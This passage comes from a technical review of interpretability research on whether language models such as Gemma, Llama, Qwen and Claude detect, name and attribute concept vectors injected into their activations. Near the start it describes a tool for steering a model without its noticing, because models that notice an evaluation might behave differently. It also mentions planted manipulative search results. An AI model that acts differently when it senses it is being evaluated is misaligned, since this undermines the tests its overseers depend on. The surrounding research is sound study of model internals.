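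At layer 37 and raw strength 4, Gemma detected 55 of the 500 concepts at least 90% of the time and never detected 63 others. Those 63 may need stronger injections, or Gemma may become incoherent before they stand out enough to detect. Finding out would require plotting detection rate against injection strength separately for each concept.

An injection can also influence the text without the model detecting it. Gemma never detected injections of "irony", but while denying any injected thought, it called its situation a philosophical joke. *avoiding steering awareness by optimizing steering* reports that the relationship between steering effectiveness and detection rate depends heavily on the model and the concept. The post presents a prototype tool for finding injection strengths that steer a model effectively without being detected, where such strengths exist. The tool is meant to keep models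 from noticing that an evaluation uses steering, because a model that notices might behave differently.

For source attribution, this means that a concept enters the output at one injection strength and the model reports an injection at another. Between these two thresholds, a model may treat the concept as its own train of thought. The "irony" answer could be an example, but the experiment didn't test this because Gemma had no way to report a thought of its own.

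### Sensing how strong an injection is

Models can judge the strength of an injection even when they are poor at reporting whether there was one. In Hahami and colleagues' comparison of two sentences, Llama 3.1 8B identified the stronger injection with 83% accuracy when the injections were at layer 3 with raw strengths of 3 and 7. Accuracy fell to chance in late layers.

In the first version of *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025), the model had to classify a single injection as weak, moderate, strong or very strong. It was right up to 70% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. That version also reported that Llama 3.1 8B could detect and name about 20% of injected concepts, as Opus 4.1 could. The revision replaced the classification task with the comparison, and concluded that a general push toward answering "yes" explained the model's apparent detections.

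The comparison is a better test than the classification task, where stronger injections might push the model toward certain labels without the model judging their strength. If a very strong injection happened to make the words "very strong" more likely, the model would look accurate. Swapping the strengths in the comparison guards against this.

Larger models can learn to classify injection strength from examples in the prompt. In one experiment, researchers injected concepts at three strengths, labeled most of the injections "low", "medium" or "high", and had the model label the last one. For each model, concept and layer, they found the largest injection at which the model could still do simple arithmetic, and scaled the strengths to that limit. This made the scale more comparable between models than raw or relative strength.

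With enough examples, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3-32B labeled nearly all injections correctly. When the researchers used new strengths, the two models' labels still rose from "low" to "medium" to "high" as the strength increased, so the models had not merely memorized three kinds of disturbance. Qwen3-8B and two Olmo models did worse and didn't generalize to new strengths.

A model can do this without recognizing an injection if it has some internal quantity that grows with strength, because the examples show which label goes with which amount. The same quantity might also respond to a word that the prompt emphasizes heavily. Researchers could check this by using injections in the examples and then testing the model on text that suggests the concept weakly or strongly.

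*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* reports that in small open models, injection strength changes how far the model shifts toward "yes" but not its sensitivity to the concept. A stronger injection can therefore raise the apparent detection rate without improving the model's knowledge of its own state.

### Which explanation fits best

The results from Gemma-3-27B with images fit a single scale of evidence better than a separate signal for source, which should keep attribution about equally accurate at every strength. Of the trials at a relative strength of 0.2 in which Gemma either gave a clean report or named the concept as seen, it attributed the concept correctly in about 60%. At 0.4, it named the concept as seen in 51% of trials. Even if it had given a clean report in every other trial, its accuracy would have been only 49%. The true figure was probably lower, because Khezresmaeilzadeh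 and colleagues chose 0.2 as the strength with the most successful reports. If the clean rate had stayed at 34.7%, its value at 0.2, accuracy at 0.4 would have been

34.7/(34.7 + 51) = 40%

At a strength of 0.1, by contrast, Gemma never named the concept as something it had seen, so its few clean reports came without such errors. Accuracy seems to fall as strength rises, as expected if there is a single scale.

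Gemma named the concept as seen less often when the injection began at the question and covered more tokens. This didn't happen only at layer 37. At layer 33 and strength 0.2, the rate fell from 24.7% to 15.3%, and clean reports rose from 8.0% to 18.7%. If more injected evidence always made a concept seem more visible, the rate should have risen, so the amount injected isn't the only thing that determines the source Gemma reports. Perhaps the extra tokens affect how the model interprets the question, or indicate that the concept didn't come from the image.

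General disruption also plays a part. It explains the garbled text in Opus 4.1 and the loss of coherence in Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B better than a change in the source the model attributes the thought to. Godet found a similar limit in his localization test, where accuracy rose from chance to a peak as he increased the strength, then fell. Because the test presupposes an injection, disruption is a more likely reason for the fall than the model mistaking the thought for part of the input.

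Gemma probably judges whether a concept is visible partly by how strong the concept is, and very strong injections probably also disrupt the model. The evidence comes from one model, mainly one layer, and three published strengths. Steering could still explain some of the apparent misattributions, and there is no good evidence yet that Claude or the large text-only models also switch from reporting an injected concept as a thought to reporting it as input.

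The available sweeps are also too coarse to show whether the change is sudden. The table lists the main ones.

| Model | Layers | Strengths | Could the model report another source? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | About two thirds through | Raw, including 2, 4 and 8 | No |
| Gemma-3-27B, text only | 37 | Raw 1, 2, 4 and 8 | No |
| Qwen3-235B | 15, from 20 to 90 | Raw 3.5, 4, 4.5, 5 and 6 | No |
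| Llama 3.1 405B | 8, from 20 to 90 | Nine raw strengths from 3 to 11 | No |
| Gemma-3-27B with images | 7, including 21, 29 and 37 | Five relative strengths, including 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 | Yes |

The sweep of Llama 3.1 405B covers the most injection strengths, but it measures only detection and naming. Lederman and Mahowald tested each concept once at each setting and averaged the results over concepts, so their curves can't distinguish a gradual change in each concept from sudden changes that happen at different strengths for different concepts.

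*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* comes closest to measuring a threshold, though its sweep changed the content of the injected vector as well as its size. The researchers averaged the vectors of concepts that Gemma rarely detected and, separately, those of concepts it often detected. They then injected vectors that moved gradually from the first average toward the second and beyond it. With the first average at 0 and the second at 1, detection followed an S-shaped curve and reached 50% at about 1.15. This is a fairly clear transition, but the experiment measured detection rather than source attribution.

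In Gemma, the range of interest for a threshold in the reported source is between strengths 0.1 and 0.4. Steps of 0.02 would give 16 strengths. Collecting five answers for each of 150 concepts at every strength would take 12,000 trials, fewer than Lederman and Mahowald ran on either of their models.

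## Finding where a correct report is lost

A strength sweep can show how often a model fails to report an injected concept correctly, but not where in the network it fails. The same wrong answer can have at least four causes:

- The signal fades. Later layers dilute or cancel the injected vector before it affects the answer.
- Nothing reads the signal. The vector is still in the residual stream, but the components that produce the report don't respond to it.
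- The model withholds the report. Information about the injection reaches the layers that choose the answer, but a stronger tendency to say "no" overrides it.
- The model files the content under the wrong source, for example by calling an injected airplane visible.

A model's answers are often not enough to tell whether an injected signal faded or persisted without being reported. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Gemma-3-27B never detected injections of "silk" or "mirrors". After an injection of "mirrors", it denied any injected thought but went on to write about the limits of self-perception, so the signal had probably not faded. After an injection of "silk", its reply had no apparent connection to silk, so the signal might have faded, or it might have persisted without anything in the model using it.

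### Patching and ablation

To find the cause, researchers use a second intervention called activation patching. They run the same prompt with and without an injection, then copy one component's output from one run into the other. Suppose a model reports 40% of injections, but only 15% when one component's output is replaced with its output from the run without an injection. Some of the reports then depended on how the injection changed that component's output. Researchers can also copy the output from the injected run into the run without an injection. If the model then reports an injection in 20% of trials, that output is enough to cause some reports by itself.

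Ablation removes a component's contribution, usually by setting it to an average or to its value in a run without an injection. The term can be confusing because if an injection normally switches a component off, ablating it this way switches it back on.

When patching a component has no effect, that is weak evidence that the component is unimportant, because others may do the same job.

### The default "no" in Gemma-3-27B

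Macar and colleagues used these methods to trace how Gemma-3-27B detects injections made at layer 37 with raw strength 4. Besides attention, each layer has an MLP, which processes each token position separately. They replaced the output of one MLP at a time with its average from runs without an injection. Replacing the layer 45 MLP's output had the largest effect, lowering the detection rate from 39.0% to 24.2%. This MLP was also the only component that significantly raised detection when they copied its output from an injected run into a run without an injection.

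To see what the MLPs were computing, the researchers used transcoders, which are separately trained networks that approximate an MLP with many features. Each feature tends to respond to a recognizable pattern, such as words about geology. Two groups of features were important for detection.

Evidence carriers become more active as the injection gets stronger. They are most common in layer 38, just after the injection. Some depend on the concept, so "granite" activates features for geological terms and "constellations" activates features for astronomy. Others are more generic and normally respond to interjections or informal transitions. There are hundreds of thousands of evidence carriers, and no small group of them is necessary for detection.

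Gate features promote the answer "No". They are mostly in layers 45 to 61 and are most active when there is no injection. Many of them normally respond to text just before or within a negative answer. During an injection, the evidence carriers suppress the gate features, which allows the model to answer "Yes". When Macar and colleagues ablated the evidence carriers for the most important gate feature, which is in layer 45, that feature's activation roughly doubled.

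They then tested the 200 features that most strongly promote "No". In runs with an injection, resetting these features to the values they take without one lowered detection from 39.5% to 10.1%, so about three quarters of the detections depended on suppressing them. Copying the suppressed values into runs without an injection made the model report an injection in up to 25.1% of trials. The 200 features that most strongly promote "Yes" had no clear effect in either direction. Gemma therefore seems to detect an injection mainly by suppressing its default answer of "No".

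Some of Gemma's misses look like withheld reports. Gemma never detected "monuments", but its evidence carriers still suppressed the main gate feature, though less than for concepts it often detects. But across concepts, the correlation between this feature's activation and the detection rate is only −0.228, so the feature alone accounts for about 5% of the variation in detection rate. Gemma detects many more injections after researchers remove its refusal direction or add a trained bias vector, which is better evidence that it withholds reports.

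### Naming the concept by a later route

A model can fail to report that it detected an injected thought and still be able to name it. When Macar and colleagues made Gemma name a thought whether or not it had detected one, ablating the gate features lowered the rate of correct names only from 57.7% to 46.2%, although the same ablation removed about three quarters of the detections. Most of the information about the concept's name must therefore reach the output another way.

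Detection peaks when the vector is injected in the middle layers, while naming keeps improving as the injection moves toward the late layers. Late injection probably helps naming because a vector added near the output can push the concept's name almost directly into the answer. Detection requires an injection early enough for evidence carriers to respond to it and for later gate features to respond to those carriers.

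Lederman and Mahowald found that Qwen3-235B often detected an injection but wrongly guessed "apple". If Qwen has the same division between detection and naming, a wrong guess could mean that the detection route worked and the naming route failed.

### The "no" gate at high strength

An evidence carrier becomes steadily more active as the injection gets stronger in the carrier's preferred direction. The main gate feature, by contrast, is most active without an injection and becomes less active as the injection gets stronger, whether the vector is added or subtracted. On a graph with subtracted vectors on the left and added vectors on the right, the gate feature's activation forms an upside-down V.

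This shape could explain why some models detect reversed vectors. Macar and colleagues took pairs of concepts that Gemma often detects and injected the difference between the two concept vectors, then the same difference with its sign reversed. Both versions triggered detection in 23.3% of these pairs, compared with 3.2% of pairs of rarely detected concepts. If detection depended only on how far a vector pointed along one "yes" direction, reversing the vector should have prevented it.

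The shape also suggests that failures at high strength occur somewhere other than the "no" gate, though no experiment has tested this directly. If the gate stays suppressed as the injection gets stronger, it can't explain why correct reports become rarer. The model may instead name the wrong concept, produce garbled text or describe the concept as something it sees. The inference is strongest for this one gate feature at the strengths that Macar and colleagues tested. Other components could still produce a "no", especially in a badly disrupted model.

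The gate features do not settle the dispute over whether injections just make models more likely to say "yes". Godet proposed that any disturbance shifts a confident "no" toward "yes", and this would also work in both directions. The gate features respond to negative answers in ordinary text, so they may support "no" on many questions. Researchers could test this by asking Gemma whether 1+1=3 under the same injection and measuring the gate features. If the features were suppressed just as much, the circuit would be a general mechanism for saying "no" that injections weaken.

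### Gate heads and router heads

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* looks for the circuit behind a different kind of report, about which of ten words, if any, received an injection. Zou, Sun and colleagues studied attention heads in three smaller models. Each attention layer contains several heads, and each head separately computes where to attend and what to copy.

They first examined the activations at the last token of the prompt. In the middle layers, these already differed between trials in which the model would name a position and trials in which it would answer "none". Information about which position had received the injection appeared suddenly in a later layer (24 in Qwen3-4B, 17 in Llama 3.1 8B and 29 in Gemma-3-12B). The models had therefore begun to determine whether to report an injection before its location was clearly available at the last token.

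Zou and colleagues then used an optimization method to select 32 middle-layer heads that jointly affected whether the model named a position. These gate heads make up 3–4% of the heads in each model. Replacing their outputs on injected trials with outputs from a run without an injection made the model answer "none" more often. Replacing their outputs on trials without an injection with outputs from an injected run made the model name a position.

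The gate heads have a similar name to Gemma's gate features but play the opposite role. Active gate features block a report, while the gate heads' outputs from an injected run make one more likely.

In the layer where the location appears, one or two router heads help select the position. When Zou and colleagues replaced a router head's output with its output from a run without an injection, the model became much worse at naming the right position. The router heads attend mostly to the token just after the injected one, perhaps because earlier layers have already moved information there. Redirecting their attention to the token after a different word usually made the model choose that word instead, although the effect was weaker and less consistent in Gemma-3-12B.

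To separate the two roles, Zou and colleagues combined outputs from different runs. For example, they took the gate heads' outputs from a run with an injection at word 3 and the router heads' outputs from a run with an injection at word 7. They copied both into a run without an injection. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the model chose each position.

| Model | Position from the gate heads' run | Position from the router heads' run | Each other position, on average |
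|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.9 | 38.0 | 1.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.2 | 37.8 | 4.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 4.9 | 40.1 | 2.0 |

The models' answers mostly followed the router heads. When a model named a position, it was the router heads' position about 76% of the time for Qwen, 66% for Gemma and 51% for Llama. The gate heads' position had little influence, and Llama named it less often than an average unrelated position.

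The gate heads did influence whether the models gave a position at all. On injected trials, all three models answered "none" more often when the gate heads' outputs came from a run without an injection, even if the router heads' outputs still came from an injected run. A model can therefore contain information about the right position and still report no injection. The router heads also have some effect on how often the model names a position, so the two roles are not completely separate.

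### Reading matters more than size

An injection can also fail because attention heads read it poorly. A head computes a query at the current position and a key at each earlier position, and the dot product of the query with each key determines how much attention that key's position receives. Injecting a concept changes the keys, but this affects attention only if the change points partly along the query.

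Suppose the query is (1, 0) and the key changes by a vector of length 5. A change of (5, 0) raises the dot product by 5, a change of (3, 4) raises it by 3, and a change of (0, 5) leaves it the same.

Zou and colleagues compared concepts whose position the models usually found with concepts whose position they usually missed. For the first group, the largest component of the key change was 1.08 to 1.22 times as large, depending on the model, and the query picked up 1.20 to 1.80 times as much per unit of that change. Similarly, the changes in what the heads copied were 1.04 to 1.22 times as large for the first group, but 1.13 to 3.85 times as well aligned with the heads' attention.

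Models therefore seem to miss some concepts more because the gate heads read the signal poorly than because the signal is too small. This helps explain why the length of a concept vector predicts so little about whether a model will detect it. However, the evidence about alignment is correlational. Zou and colleagues showed that a few main components of the gate heads' outputs are important for the reports, but they did not change the alignment to test whether this would make a missed concept detectable.

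### Why one study points to MLPs and the other to attention

The two studies seem to disagree about which parts of the network produce a report. Macar and colleagues examined the 50 attention heads that seemed most important in Gemma-3-27B and found that none added useful information about whether the model would detect a concept. Removing a whole attention layer also had little effect. But Zou and colleagues strongly changed reports by intervening on a few dozen heads.

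Much of the difference probably comes from the tasks. Macar and colleagues followed Lindsey's method, in which the injection continues while the model answers. The vector is therefore present at the position where the model answers "yes" or "no", and an MLP there can respond to it directly. Zou and colleagues injected the concept at one earlier word. Because MLPs work on each position separately, only attention could carry information about the injection to the position where the model answers.

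The methods differ as well. Macar and colleagues tested attention heads and attention layers one at a time, so they could have missed heads in different layers that do the same job. Zou and colleagues selected 32 heads together, which makes such groups easier to find, but they did not study the MLPs.

The results are compatible if attention brings the evidence to the final position and MLPs there help turn it into an answer. Nobody has yet traced both parts in one model on one task. Zou and colleagues point out that a transcoder only approximates the original MLP, so its features may not exactly match the model's own computation. The attention heads they study are part of the original network, but their results cover only models of up to 12 billion parameters, each tested at one injection layer and one strength.

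### How an injection fades

Hahami and colleagues traced an injection through the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B. They injected a concept into one of five sentences at layer 2 and measured which sentence gained the most attention from each head at the end of the prompt. In layer 3, all 32 heads shifted their attention most toward the correct sentence in every trial. Average accuracy was still 67–97% in layers 4 to 8 but fell to 37% in layers 20 to 31, compared with 20% for guessing.

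The activations also became more like those in a run without an injection, and their component along the injected vector shrank roughly exponentially from layer to layer.

Hahami and colleagues used the logit lens to see which sentence number the model ranked highest at each layer. That number was correct in 28% of trials at layer 4, 60% by layer 12 and 72% by layer 20. Accuracy rose as the injected vector faded, which suggests that the network had converted the disturbance into information about its location, which measuring only the injected direction would miss.

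Hahami and colleagues propose that injections in later layers fail because too few layers remain to form an answer and because the network dampens the vector before it can influence the output. The first reason is more convincing, because a vector injected at layer 20 has fewer layers in which to fade than one injected at layer 2, so fading alone should favor the later injection.

A better explanation may be that later injections come after the heads that would have read them. Zou and colleagues found the router head at layer 17 of the same model, so this head can't pass on anything injected after that layer. This can't explain every failure, because injections at layers 11 and 14 also failed in Hahami and colleagues' test. Their model also favored the right sentence in most trials by layer 12, so the router head can't be the only route. The two tasks used different prompts and injection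 strengths, and the model may not use the same heads for both.

### Withheld reports and misattributed ones

In the image experiments, Gemma-3-27B stopped giving any correct reports after either of two changes to the prompt. One change asked for the INJECTED field before the SEEN field, and the other used an introduction adapted from Lindsey. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues tested whether the two failures had the same cause by pushing the model toward reporting an injection.

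They made a report direction from trials with the standard prompt. They injected each of 75 concepts at layer 37 and stopped just before the model answered INJECTED. They split these trials in half by how strongly the model leaned toward "yes" and subtracted the lower half's average layer-45 activation from the upper half's. They then added this direction at layer 45 while testing the other 75 concepts.

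When the prompt asked for INJECTED first, adding the direction at a relative strength of 0.2 raised the rate of reported injections from 0% to 80%. Clean reports rose from 0% to 38.7%, about as high as with the standard prompt, so the concept had been available all along. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues call this failure to report an available concept a closed report gate.

With the adapted introduction, the direction raised the rate of reported injections to 39%, but clean reports reached only 2.7%. Gemma still listed the injected concept under SEEN in 49% of trials. The direction made the model more likely to report an injection but did not change the source it gave for the concept, which is the pattern expected from source misattribution.

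With the standard prompt, the direction produced false alarms in 83% of trials without an injection, and the model named thoughts such as "apple" and "happiness". The recovered reports could therefore come from a model that was forced to say "yes" and then named the concept through steering. When INJECTED came first, however, there was only one false alarm on 12 neutral images, compared with reports in 80% of injected trials. The difference suggests that some evidence of the injection was present and that the direction helped that evidence reach the answer. Twelve images are too few to measure the false-alarm rate well, since one false alarm in 12 is compatible with a true rate of more than 30%.

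The report direction and the most important MLP for detection are both at layer 45 of the same model. The direction may work by suppressing the same gate features, but nobody has checked this. The matching layer is weak evidence, because Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues published results for the report direction only at that layer.

Whether the model withheld a report also depended on the layer where the concept was injected. When the prompt asked for INJECTED first, Gemma reported none of the injections at layer 37 but 25.3% of those at layer 33, though it gave clean reports in only 5.3% of trials. Perhaps the four extra layers let the model begin processing the injection before it had to answer.

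### When an image interferes

A visible object also suppressed Gemma's reports of injected thoughts. To find where this happened, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues showed the model an object and injected an unrelated concept at layer 37. From a chosen layer onward, they replaced the activations at all 256 image tokens with those from a plain gray image. This removed information about the object from the image tokens in those layers but kept any that had already moved to the text.

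When the replacement began at layer 5 or 15, the rate of clean reports returned to about 33%, close to the 34.7% for a gray image. When it began at layer 25 or later, the rate stayed at 0.7–2.7%. The text positions must therefore pick up the interfering information between layers 15 and 25, well before the injection at layer 37.

The late replacement also led Gemma to report the injected concept as visible in 69–77% of trials, far more than the 22.7% when the image was gray throughout. By layer 25, the model may have registered that the picture contains an object but still rely on the image tokens for its details, so that the injected concept replaces those details when they disappear. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues consider their results consistent with this explanation, but they did not measure a separate representation of whether the image contains an object.

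Injections at the image tokens fit the same timing. Adding visual concept vectors between layers 5 and 21 made Gemma report an object that was not in the image, but adding them at layers 29 and 37 did not. By those later layers, the text positions were apparently no longer taking information from the image tokens.

### Which representations can reach a report

A researcher who can clearly read a concept from a model's activations can't assume that the model can report it. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) finds in two model families that the circuits that encode a concept and the circuits that generate output do not overlap causally.

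Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed a way to find the representations that a model can put into words. Their main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each layer, they measured how a small change in an activation would affect the model's final activations at the same token and later ones, then averaged this effect over many texts:

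J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Here h is the activation at the chosen layer and h_final is the activation after the last layer. Multiplying an activation by J and converting the result to logits gives a ranked list of words that the activation would tend to make the model say, now or later. This method is called the Jacobian lens. Averaging over 1,000 prompts separates a general tendency to mention a concept from its effect in a particular sentence.

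Each word has its own direction, and about 25 of these directions are typically active at once. Gurnee and colleagues use the term J-space for the activations that can be built from a few such directions. The J-space accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activations. They compare it to a global workspace, a term from neuroscience for a small store of information that many parts of the brain can use. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), far more parts of the network read from and write to these directions than ordinary ones, about a hundred times as many in some places.

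To test whether reports depend on the J-space, Gurnee and colleagues made concept vectors with Lindsey's method and split each one into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The part inside accounted for a median of 6–7% of the vector's variance, or about a quarter of its length. They scaled the two parts to the same size before comparing them.

In one test, Claude was asked to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Replacing the J-space part of its choice with that of another item put the new item among Claude's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Replacing the part outside the J-space did so in only 5%.

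A test with injected thoughts gave a similar result. Injecting the J-space part of a concept's vector often led Claude to name the concept, while injecting the rest rarely did, even at several times the strength. When the researchers also kept the concept from re-entering the J-space in later layers, the rest had almost no effect. They measured whether Claude named the concept correctly, so the test shows which part of the vector supports identification, not which part supports detection.

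Most of an ordinary concept vector therefore contributes little to naming the concept, even though it disturbs the model. Two injections of the same relative strength could differ greatly in how much they add to the J-space. Reporting the strength of the J-space part separately in a sweep might explain some of the differences between concepts.

The J-space may also explain some default guesses. When Gurnee and colleagues started Claude's reply with a claim that it had detected an injected thought, Claude's most likely guess was "elephant". The lens had already shown "elephant" while Claude was reading the question. Claude seems to take its answer partly from whatever reportable concept is present in the prompt, whether or not anyone injected it.

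### Information the model uses but doesn't report

Claude can also use information that is not in its J-space. In one test, it continued a passage whose lines were all about the same length, and it broke its own lines in the right place. No numbers appeared in the J-space as it read. When it had to say how long a line was, numbers appeared there, and changing them changed its answer. The same change did not affect where it broke its lines.

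A model can therefore also fail to report something because the question has not been asked. In this case, the model could use the line length for one task before it could report it. Information about a thought's source might behave the same way. Even if some internal computation separates injected concepts from read ones, the model may need advance notice of a source question before it can put the difference into words.

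Detecting an anomaly may not require the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a Spanish passage with one French sentence and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. When asked to name the language, Claude then called the passage French, but it still detected that the language changed partway through. The anomaly was in the text rather than injected, and the swap affected only the languages' names. Still, the result fits with those from Gemma, where detection and naming mostly take different routes.

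The Jacobian lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and it gives little useful information in the first third of the network. It might therefore miss reportable content.

### Anomaly or source

None of these studies has found a circuit that represents the source of an injected concept, rather than just the presence, location or content of an anomaly. Gemma's gate features are the clearest example of this limitation. When Macar and colleagues copied the features' suppressed state into a run without an injection, the model often reported an injection anyway. Later layers evidently respond to the state of the gate features, whatever caused it.

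An obsessive prompt might suppress the same gate features. In Singh and colleagues' test, Gemma-3-27B reported injections on almost half of the trials in which only the prompt pushed it toward a concept. Strong content from the text could explain these mistakes if it can also activate evidence carriers. This is a guess, because none of the circuit studies recorded the gate features under such a prompt.

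Router heads come closer to identifying a source, since they help the model say which word received the injection. But a misspelled word and an injected concept can both occur at word 7, so position alone doesn't identify the source, and Zou and colleagues did not test whether the router heads respond differently to the two. The report direction in the image experiments influences whether Gemma reports an injection, but it did not change the source Gemma gave when Gemma called the concept visible.

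The J-space contains more promising candidates. When Claude copied a sentence while following an instruction to concentrate on citrus fruits, the lens showed "orange" along with words such as "thinking" and "imagery". When Claude read search results planted to manipulate it, the lens showed "injection" and "fake". These words describe where content came from or how Claude is using it. Nobody has tested whether Claude relies on them to attribute a concept to a source.

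A direct test would compare two runs that represent "sushi" equally strongly, one because of the text and the other because of an injection. Researchers would copy one component's output from the injected run into the text run. If the model still detected the concept and named it correctly but attributed it to an injection, the component would carry information about the source. Copying the output in the opposite direction should make the model attribute the injected concept to the text.

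## Improving attribution by prompting and training

If a model has information about an injection but doesn't report it, a better prompt or extra training might get it to do so. Both have greatly improved detection and, to a lesser extent, naming of the injected concept. It is much less clear whether either helps a model tell an injected concept from one in its text, because most studies never put the concept in the text. Some of these methods could even make attribution worse, since a model that reports injections more readily may also report one when the concept came from the prompt.

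### Explaining to the model how it could know

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of prompting on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model with 64 layers. They injected a concept vector at layers 21–42 while the model processed an opening message and a fixed reply. They then removed the vector and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought in its previous message. The text was the same with and without the injection, and the vector no longer pushed the model toward any word, so any difference in the answer had to come from what the model had stored about the earlier tokens.

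An injection raised the probability that the model would continue "The answer is" with "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%, so almost all sampled answers would have been denials. In the logit lens, however, the probability of "yes" began to rise around layer 48 and came close to 100% on injected trials by about layer 60, then fell sharply in the last two or three layers. Lederman and Mahowald saw a similar late reversal in larger models.

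Pearson-Vogel and colleagues then added a document to the prompt. It explained how attention gives a transformer access to its earlier activations and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. With this document, the probability of "yes" was 39.9% on injected trials and 0.8% on trials without an injection.

The document must have helped the model use information it already had, because a general bias toward answering "yes" can't explain this result. Raising false alarms from 0.2% to 0.8% requires multiplying the odds of "yes" by about four. The same change in odds would have raised the rate on injected trials from 0.3% to about 1.2%, far below the observed 39.9%.

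Other documents of similar length helped much less, including filler text, a cheerful article about gardening and a history of introspection in psychology. The model's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on trials with and without an injection) was 70% with the explanation and at most 57% with the other documents.

The model also got better at naming the injected concept, though unevenly. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues had it pick the concept from a shuffled list of nine, and calculated how much its choice revealed about the right answer (the mutual information), which is 0 bits for guessing and log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits for perfect choices. The explanation raised this from 0.61 to 1.05 bits, measured at layer 62. With the explanation, the model gave the right answer a probability of 43% on average across the nine concepts, but 99.7% when the answer was "programming", and it almost never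 chose "bread".

### When the explanation is wrong

In another version of the prompt, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues told the model that they had fine-tuned its weights to favor a concept, and asked whether it detected the fine-tuning. They actually injected the concept into the activations, as before. With the same document about introspection, balanced accuracy was 84%, higher than with the true description. They conclude that the model can't determine what kind of intervention took place.

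This result matters most for source attribution because the model detected that something had happened but accepted whichever cause the prompt named. The prompt didn't include the correct cause as an alternative, though, so the model might have done better if it could have chosen between the two causes.

The model also did well, at 68–84%, when asked whether some concept seemed "particularly salient", a question that doesn't mention the cause. It scored highest with the filler text. But a concept can be salient because the user has just written about it, so a good score on this question isn't evidence of attribution.

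The explanation does not help every model, either. Qwen2.5-72B reached 88.6% with it, but Llama 3.3 70B fell from 75.2% with no document to 37.9%, largely because its false alarms rose to 97%. Those figures imply that it said "yes" on only about 73% of injected trials, less often than on trials without an injection. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found that a hint describing injections as "strong associations" made Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-235B detect fewer of them and raise more false alarms.

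Pearson-Vogel and colleagues didn't test concepts that the text suggests. They point out that a prompt also changes the activations, so a model that mistakes this effect for an injection may have access to its state and be wrong only about the cause.

### Preference training

Developers usually turn a base model into an assistant in stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In direct preference optimization (DPO), it trains on pairs of answers and learns to make the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one.

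*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* compares these stages in OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers published a version from each. The base and supervised versions often reported injections, but no more often when there had been one than when there hadn't. The DPO version was the first to detect some injections with almost no false alarms.

To find out which part of DPO was responsible, the researchers trained the supervised version further in several ways. The table gives the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, in percentage points, so a model that can't tell the two kinds of trial apart scores zero.

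| Training | Detection minus false alarms | Detects and names (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised version, no further training | −11.5 | 1.7 |
| Imitating only the preferred answers | −13.5 | 4.6 |
| DPO | +14.4 | 7.0 |
| DPO with shuffled preferences | +0.6 | 3.6 |
| DPO with reversed preferences | −21.8 | 1.0 |
| DPO applied directly to the base model | +8.4 | 2.4 |

The improvement seems to come from the contrast between better and worse answers, since imitating the better answers alone didn't help. The subject of the data mattered much less. Training on any single domain produced some improvement, and leaving any one out did no serious harm. Ordinary preference data doesn't involve injections, so the model can't have learned to recognize a particular kind of vector from it. Throughout, the model remained poor at naming what had been injected.

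One plausible explanation is that preference training gives the model a default "no", which an injection can then suppress. The gate circuit behind this behavior in Gemma is absent from its base model. A base model may have information about the injection without using it in yes-or-no answers. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, the base version of the closely related OLMo 3 32B could identify which sentence had received an injection, though with different injection settings.

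Answering "no" by default prevents false alarms on ordinary prompts, but it doesn't ensure correct attribution. Gemma-3-27B answers "no" by default, yet it reported injections on almost half of Singh and colleagues' gaslight trials, in which only the text pushed it toward a concept.

### Making denial less likely

Training can also make the default "no" too strong. In the strength sweep of Gemma-3-27B, removing the refusal direction raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, with a false alarm rate of 7.3%. Results were similar in four other models of 8 to 32 billion parameters. Fine-tuning models to prefer answers that affirm having thoughts and internal states also raised detection.

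Most of this gain was in detection. Gemma named the right concept more often only because it reported more injections. Among the injections it detected, the share it named correctly fell from 43% (4.6/10.8) before the change to 38% (24.1/63.8) afterward.

Training a single bias vector, which the model adds to its activations on every input, worked better. On concepts not used in training, the vector raised the rate of detecting an injected concept by about 75 percentage points and the rate of both detecting and naming it by about 55 points, without increasing false alarms.

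The vector is the same on every trial, so it can't carry information about whether there was an injection. It can only change how the model uses the information it already has. Suppose the logit for "yes" is 10 below the logit for "no" on ordinary trials and 2 below on injected ones. Ignoring other answers, the model says "yes" on almost none of the ordinary trials and 12% of the injected ones. If the vector raises "yes" by 4 logits relative to "no" on every trial, "yes" is 6 below on ordinary trials and 2 above on injected ones, and the model now says "yes" on 0.2% of ordinary trials and 88% of injected ones. Detection rises by 76 points with hardly any false alarms, although the vector has given the model no new information about its state.

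The real bias vector may work in a more complicated way, but if it does something like this, it could harm attribution. Suppose an obsessive prompt about sushi also brings "yes" to 2 logits below "no". The push would then raise false reports on that prompt from 12% to 88%. Measuring false alarms on neutral prompts would not reveal this.

### Training models to detect injections

Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, trained seven open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, to report injections. They injected each vector at the last token of the prompt, about two thirds of the way through the network. In half of the examples for this task, the model had to name an injected concept. In another quarter, the prompt suggested a concept other than the injected one. The rest had either a random vector or no injection, and the model had to deny any injected thought.

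On 121 new concepts, Qwen2.5-32B had the highest detection rate, 95.5%, up from 7.9% before training, and it named 71.2% of the concepts. Llama 3 8B had a detection rate of only 43.3% and named 29.1% of the concepts. None of the models reported an injection when there was none.

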